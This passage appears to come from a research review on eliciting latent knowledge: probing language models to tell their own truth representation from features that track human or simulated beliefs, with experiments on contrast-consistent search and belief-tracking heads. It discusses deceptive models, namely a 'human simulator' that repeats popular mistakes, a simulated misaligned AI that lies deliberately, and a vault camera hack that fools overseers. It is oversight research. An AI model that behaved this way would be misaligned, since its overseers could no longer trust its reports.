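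The value itself can therefore be missing from the end of the question until late in the network, so a researcher who looked there at layer 40 could miss a fact that the model was about to use.

This mechanism could let answers about belief and reality draw on the same stored record, but the study does not test this directly because its questions cover only what characters believe. Sahin and colleagues provide some evidence by comparing the effects of patching each attention head in belief stories and in stories with no observer, where the questions were only about the present state of the world. For patches that changed which answer was correct, the correlation was 0.91, so largely the same heads retrieve the answer in both cases. They caution that the separate signal for an outdated belief has not been shown to be the direction that distinguishes true statements from false ones.

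Steele and colleagues also tested beliefs the model has to infer from what a character saw, which is closer to the human simulator in the SmartVault. Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna. Changing which painter Carol saw changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer about Carol's belief in 99 per cent of cases. In the models without instruction training, subspaces trained on stated beliefs controlled inferred ones, and vice versa, at 74 to 97 per cent of their own range. These models therefore seem to represent an inferred belief in much the same subspace as one the prompt states.

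### Facts known from training

In all these experiments the prompt states the facts, so a model can find the real colour by rereading a sentence. The argument against the causal test is mainly about facts a model has learned in training or worked out, and the mechanism for those may be different.

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang et al., 2026) describes a study in which an AI research system contrasted facts learned in training with beliefs stated in the prompt. In Pythia-1B, removing one attention head reduced correct reports of a character's belief from 86 to 34 per cent, while answers about the fact were still 71 per cent correct. Removing three other heads reduced correct answers about the fact from 78 to 21 per cent and raised correct reports of the belief to 100 per cent. This is evidence that separate components handle the two kinds of question, though the model is very small. After the second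 removal, the model may have reported every belief correctly only because it had started to repeat the prompt whatever the question was.

Even a single fact may depend on different components in different tasks. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) searched for the attention heads and neurons that a model needs for one fact in one kind of task. The tasks included open questions, true-or-false judgements and two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country that contains a given landmark. For the official languages of countries in OLMo-2-7B, removing the components for one task lowered accuracy on that task by 29 to 89 per cent, but changed accuracy on the same fact in other tasks by no more than 8 per cent.

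The search penalised components that affected other tasks, so it shows that separable components exist, though the tasks may still share others. But if every task depended equally on a single store of facts, the search should have found no separable components. A truth feature fitted to true-or-false judgements might therefore fail a causal test on open questions even in an honest model, because the model retrieves the same fact through different components.

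## Telling the two features apart on questions people cannot answer

A researcher could also try to choose among truth-like features without looking at the model's answers. In 2022, Burns proposed a way to do this for a future language model that learns by predicting text and becomes far better informed than people. The proposal assumes that the model does not try to disguise its activations, and it depends on four hypotheses.

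1. The model consistently represents only a few truth-like features. For a random question, it may help to compute whether an answer is true and whether a person would think so, but seldom whether Bill Gates in particular would.
2. Researchers can find all of these features, for instance by running contrast-consistent search repeatedly and requiring each new feature to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones.
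3. One of them is the model's own belief, so a few bits of information are enough to pick it out.
4. Researchers can supply those bits without labels.

Burns expected one to three bits to remain (two to eight candidates) and thought that even ten bits (1,024 candidates) would not be very different.

The third hypothesis needs support, because a model might not need to represent truths that nobody has written down in order to predict text. Burns imagined a prompt that lists hard questions, each with a correct answer that no person knows. A good enough predictor should continue with more correct answers, and representing which answers are true would help it do so. Burns put the probability of this hypothesis at about 75 to 80 per cent, mostly on the condition that developers could adjust the prompt or the training to make it true. Burns also guessed that current models may represent only something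 like what a human would say is true. The quirky models represented both Alice's and Bob's views, which shows that two truth-like features can coexist, but this evidence covers only facts that people know.

### Confidence as the tie-breaker

Suppose the search returns two features, one for human belief and one for the model's belief. Burns would compare them on yes-or-no questions that only a superhuman model can answer. The human-belief feature should give yes and no about equal probability because people don't know the answers, while the model-belief feature should give a probability close to 0 or 1.

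The formula Burns and colleagues used for contrast-consistent search penalises probabilities near 0.5. On questions people cannot answer, the search should therefore favour the feature that gives probabilities closer to 0 or 1.

However, a linear probe's confidence depends on its weight. The probe multiplies the reading along a direction by this weight and converts the result to a probability, and large weights score better under the formula. Suppose people lean very slightly one way or the other on these questions, giving human-belief readings of ±0.1, compared with ±1 for a firm opinion. A weight of 3 turns these readings into probabilities of 0.57 and 0.43, but a weight of 30 turns them into 0.95 and 0.05. For a fair comparison, the researcher would first have to fix the weight using ordinary questions.

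Existing methods do badly on questions that people cannot answer. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B a mixture of solutions to school mathematics problems and political claims with no objective answer. They measured how much of the variation in a method's truth scores came from the mathematics. A value of 1 would mean every political claim got the average mathematics score, and 0.5 would mean the two sets of scores had the same distribution. No method that lacked labels for these items reached 0.6, although some ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones more than 80 per cent of the time. Political claims are only a rough stand-in for questions that a superhuman model could answer, but the result gives reason to doubt a probe's probabilities.

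People who don't know the answer to a question don't always consider yes and no equally likely. Nobody knows whether a particular new company will be among the world's ten largest in twenty years, but almost everyone would confidently say no. Telling the two features apart requires questions on which people have no opinion either way, which researchers can find by asking people.

### People who are wrong and sure of it

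One reader of the proposal objected that a simulated person could be confident on exactly the questions where the two features disagree. People who think they have all the relevant evidence are often sure of themselves, even if someone is deceiving them. In the vault example, after a thief has hacked the camera, the truth feature might give a probability of 0.01 that the diamond is there, while the human-belief feature might give 0.99. Both probabilities are close to certainty, so the tie-breaker doesn't apply.

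Burns replied that researchers can choose questions on which people have no real opinion. The reader agreed that this might work. In the vault, a screen in plain view of the camera could hide the pedestal and come down later. While the screen is up, a viewer cannot tell whether the diamond is there, but the predictor must infer this to predict the rest of the video. The truth feature should therefore be confident about whether the diamond is there, unlike the feature for the viewer's current belief.

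The researcher would then have to trust the chosen feature in the scenes with a hacked camera, but a feature that tracks what the viewer will believe by the end of the video could pass the same test. While a screen hides the pedestal, this feature gives the correct answer with high confidence, because the viewer will soon see the pedestal. After a successful hack, it indicates that the diamond is present, because the viewer will never find out otherwise. Computing this human-belief feature would help a model predict people's judgements. Testing on questions whose answers people never learn would exclude it, but computing those answers is less useful for predicting what people see or write.

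Another reader suggested a stricter consistency check. If a feature marks "P" and "P implies Q" as true, it should also mark "Q" as true, and a superhuman model's own beliefs should pass such checks more often than its simulation of a person's beliefs. This could help rule out a feature that simulates someone with muddled opinions, but it would help less if the simulated person is an expert with coherent beliefs.

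### What a misaligned AI would say

Burns considered a third candidate, a feature that represents what a misaligned AI system would say. A test based on confidence can't rule it out, because such a system could be as well informed as the model.

Burns sketched another approach for a researcher who has two candidates, the model's own belief and the misaligned system's statements, but does not know which is which. The misaligned system lies exactly where the two disagree. If it has to lie deliberately, a simulation of it should contain features that track when it is lying. The researcher could therefore label each question by whether the candidates disagree, then try to predict those labels from each candidate's representations. The candidate whose representations predict the labels better is the misaligned system's.

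This assumes that the researcher can tell which representations belong to which candidate, even though both are in the same network. It also depends on the simulated system lying deliberately, since one that was sincerely mistaken would have no such signal. Burns presented the idea only as a rough sketch, for a simulated system that is unaware of the test.

### Whether truth stays simple

Christiano replied to Burns that rival features would not be a big problem if truth had a very simple representation. A linear probe is much simpler than a procedure for calculating answers that look true, so a preference for simple probes would exclude the procedure. Stricter consistency checks could rule out any less elaborate rivals. Christiano added that labels would matter little in that case, since a supervised method with the same preference for simplicity should also find the truth.

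This argument works well against a rival feature that the probe would have to compute itself, but less well against one that the model has already computed. Working out what people believe helps a model predict text, and once the model has done so, a linear probe may be able to read the result as easily as the truth. In the quirky models, linear probes could recover Bob's view as well as Alice's.

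Christiano's main doubt was about truths beyond human knowledge. Training on human text gives a model a reason to connect the facts people discuss with sentences about them. Christiano saw less reason to expect the model to have a simple representation of whether a sentence is true if only the model understands its subject. The outcome depends on whether reporting the truth is simpler than using the same knowledge to give whichever answer minimises the loss. Christiano still thought it more likely than not that truth would stay simple, at least for some time past human level, and wanted to see the method tried on Go-playing networks, which have never learned from true sentences.

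### Label-free methods that found Alice's opinion

The hypothesis that truth-like features are few has drawn the most detailed criticism. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that for any way of dividing a set of questions into yes and no, some probe reproduces that division and scores perfectly on the contrast-consistent formula. The proof doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can do this, so they also ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They compared contrast-consistent search with two simpler label-free methods, PCA and k-means. PCA takes the direction along which the activations vary most, and k-means sorts the activations into two clusters. They ran each method from 50 random starting points.

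In their first experiment, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about whether film reviews were positive. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent, which is chance, and many of the contrast-consistent probes identified the added word perfectly. This is surprising, because both texts in a pair end in the same word, so a probe that detected only that word would violate the formula. In the discussion of a post about the paper, a team member explained that the model also represents how the word combines with the answer before it. A probe that detects this combination satisfies the formula.

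In the second experiment, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and stated a randomly chosen opinion as hers. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but did badly on the reviews themselves. Stating the opinion once was enough to produce this result in Chinchilla. For T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model, the team stated it five times.

The third experiment left Alice's opinion implicit. The task was to identify the topic of a text, and the prompt described Alice as someone who dislikes capitalism and always answers wrongly when the topic is a company. On new texts about companies, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes matched Alice's answer, though they did well on other topics. The two simpler methods mostly identified companies correctly.

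A label-free search can therefore find something other than the truth, but it is less clear that these searches found a belief. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that in the second experiment the probes may have detected only whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appeared twice. The third experiment avoids this problem, but each of its texts ended with a statement of Alice's choice. A probe that detected whether that statement was accurate would also match Alice's choice.

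Canavan and colleagues found a milder effect with a wider range of methods. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to mathematics problems and added that a professor favoured one of the answers, which they chose at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Changing the punctuation of one solution lowered it by less than 5 points, and changing the tense by less than 2. In a separate test, the team asked whether political statements were factually correct. The labels from all but one family of methods matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy.

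*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports better results for a label-free method, which can match or exceed human supervision on a variety of tasks, including training a general assistant. This suggests that a search can find useful information in models without labels. But a good human-belief feature would also agree with correct labels on tasks that people can check, so this agreement doesn't show which feature the search found. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes this gap in similar terms, as the problem of distinguishing what a model knows from what an entity it simulates knows.

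### How many simulated views

Farquhar and colleagues expect many truth-like features, because representing superstitions and the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet. They add that some of these features may appear only with particular prompts, and that the simulated entities need not be human. A misaligned superintelligence would probably have a good model of an aligned one. It might also simulate a copy of itself that is wrong only about the question at hand, since imagining being wrong is a useful way to reason. Such entities would be confident on questions people can't answer, so Burns's tie-breaker would not exclude them.

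They admit they have no solid empirical evidence for this. They tried to find the beliefs of other entities using statements that linked political positions to mistaken beliefs, but the resulting probes were inconsistent and inaccurate. Most of the team still put the probability that the method could find such beliefs at 90 to 95 per cent, and one member put it at 75 per cent.

A reader of Burns's proposal gave an example with far more candidates. Suppose each fact has its own axis in activation space, with a reading of +1 for the true statement and −1 for its negation. With three facts, all eight directions of the form (±1, ±1, ±1) are consistent, because each gives a statement and its negation opposite readings. With 100 facts, there are 2¹⁰⁰ such directions. A network's parameters do limit how many features it can compute, as someone replied, but the search accepts any consistent direction,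 including those the network doesn't use as a feature. The reader thought this exact arrangement unlikely, but expected real networks to store facts in groups, such as those that one political party accepts and another rejects.

The similarity of the candidates may be a bigger problem than their number. A reliable label on a question that divides the candidates evenly eliminates half of them, so 10 such labels would reduce 1,024 candidates to one, and 20 would be enough for a million. But if a copy of the model is wrong about only one question, no number of labels on other questions can eliminate it.

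### Whether a base model has beliefs to find

Another reader objected that Chinchilla is a base model, trained only to predict text, so everything in it simulates the people who produced the text. On this view, it has no hidden knowledge of its own, though further training might create some. The closest thing to such knowledge would be a weighted average of everyone's opinions, which the model then adjusts to suit the writer. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* describes a related 2026 account, the Persona Selection Model, in which a model constantly selects the persona that best fits the context.

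A reply in the same discussion gave an example in which a mother bakes cookies, her children expect to find them in the kitchen, and the father has secretly eaten them all. To predict what the children will find, a model has to represent what is in the kitchen, even though every child believes something else. It would also be simpler for the model to represent one reality and store each story or opinion as a small departure from it than to learn every viewpoint separately.

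Separating facts from a character's beliefs helps a text predictor with the story, but the narrator knows what happened, so the story doesn't show that a model would compute anything people don't know. News is a better example because an article about tomorrow's events depends on facts that nobody has today, and a model that could work them out would predict the article better. The objection therefore fails as a general claim about base models, but it may well be true of the weaker models that researchers have tested.

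### A causal test on disagreement items

Burns's tie-breaker could help identify the truth feature, and a causal test could then measure whether the model uses that feature to answer. The test would have to use questions that people confidently get wrong, since those are where an honest model and a human simulator give different answers.

The two-feature model shows why the choice matters. Let the human-belief feature, b, be zero when people have no opinion. The honest model answers from the truth feature, t, and the human simulator answers from b. A mixed model uses both, weighting t by 0.5 and b by 1.

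| Model | People's opinion | Answer without intervention | After reversing t | After reversing b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Wrong | True | Changes | Stays the same |
| Honest | None | True | Changes | Nothing to reverse |
| Human simulator | Wrong | Popular | Stays the same | Changes |
| Human simulator | None | Undetermined | Stays the same | Nothing to reverse |
| Mixed | Wrong | Popular | Stays the same | Changes |
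| Mixed | None | True | Changes | Nothing to reverse |

On questions where people have no opinion, the mixed model gives the true answer, and reversing the truth feature changes that answer. When people are wrong, the model repeats their mistake, and reversing the truth feature does not change the answer. A researcher who ran the causal test only on questions where people have no opinion would conclude that the model reports its beliefs. That conclusion would be wrong for the questions people get wrong, which matter most.

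The simulator's results are the same whether its truth feature is parallel or upstream, as long as people's mistakes come from appearances and not from the truth. If a model derives its false answer from the true one, as in the secret-bit game, reversing t early also changes the false answer.

Questions without a popular answer also produce unreliable counts. The simulator's score is close to zero on these questions, so a slight side effect of steering can decide the answer. The researcher would need to compare the results with those from steering along random directions and record the change in score.

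The researcher could guard against a false null by repeating the intervention while the model reports its own view. A possible way to get such reports is to tell the model during training how good its evaluator is, and then ask it in use to answer for an ideal evaluator, as *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes.

### Where the labels could come from

A researcher can find questions on which two candidate features differ without using labels, by comparing their readings. Surveys can establish what people think. If there are only two candidates, the one that matches the surveys represents human belief and the other must represent the truth. That conclusion depends on Burns's first three hypotheses. If the search has also found features for a simulated expert or a misaligned AI, eliminating popular opinion still leaves several candidates.

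Without those hypotheses, somebody has to supply correct answers. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) describes the general procedure of training several classifiers that fit the same data but differ on other inputs, then requesting labels for the items that best distinguish them. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) likewise treats the final choice as needing additional information, such as a few labelled examples.

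Researchers can label some questions later, once people learn the answers. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose position astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Nobody could check the answer until Johann Galle observed the planet through a telescope in September 1846. Researchers could similarly record a model's readings on open scientific questions and wait for the results. But these labels would cover only what people eventually find out, and a feature for what people will come to believe would match them just as well as the truth feature.

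Another suggestion from the discussion of Burns's proposal is to avoid choosing between the two features and treat an outcome as suspect if any consistent and prominent feature distinguishes it from obviously good outcomes. In the vault, this would catch every theft that the truth feature registers, if the search can find that feature. The owner would also get a false alarm whenever a simulated viewer wrongly thought the diamond was gone.
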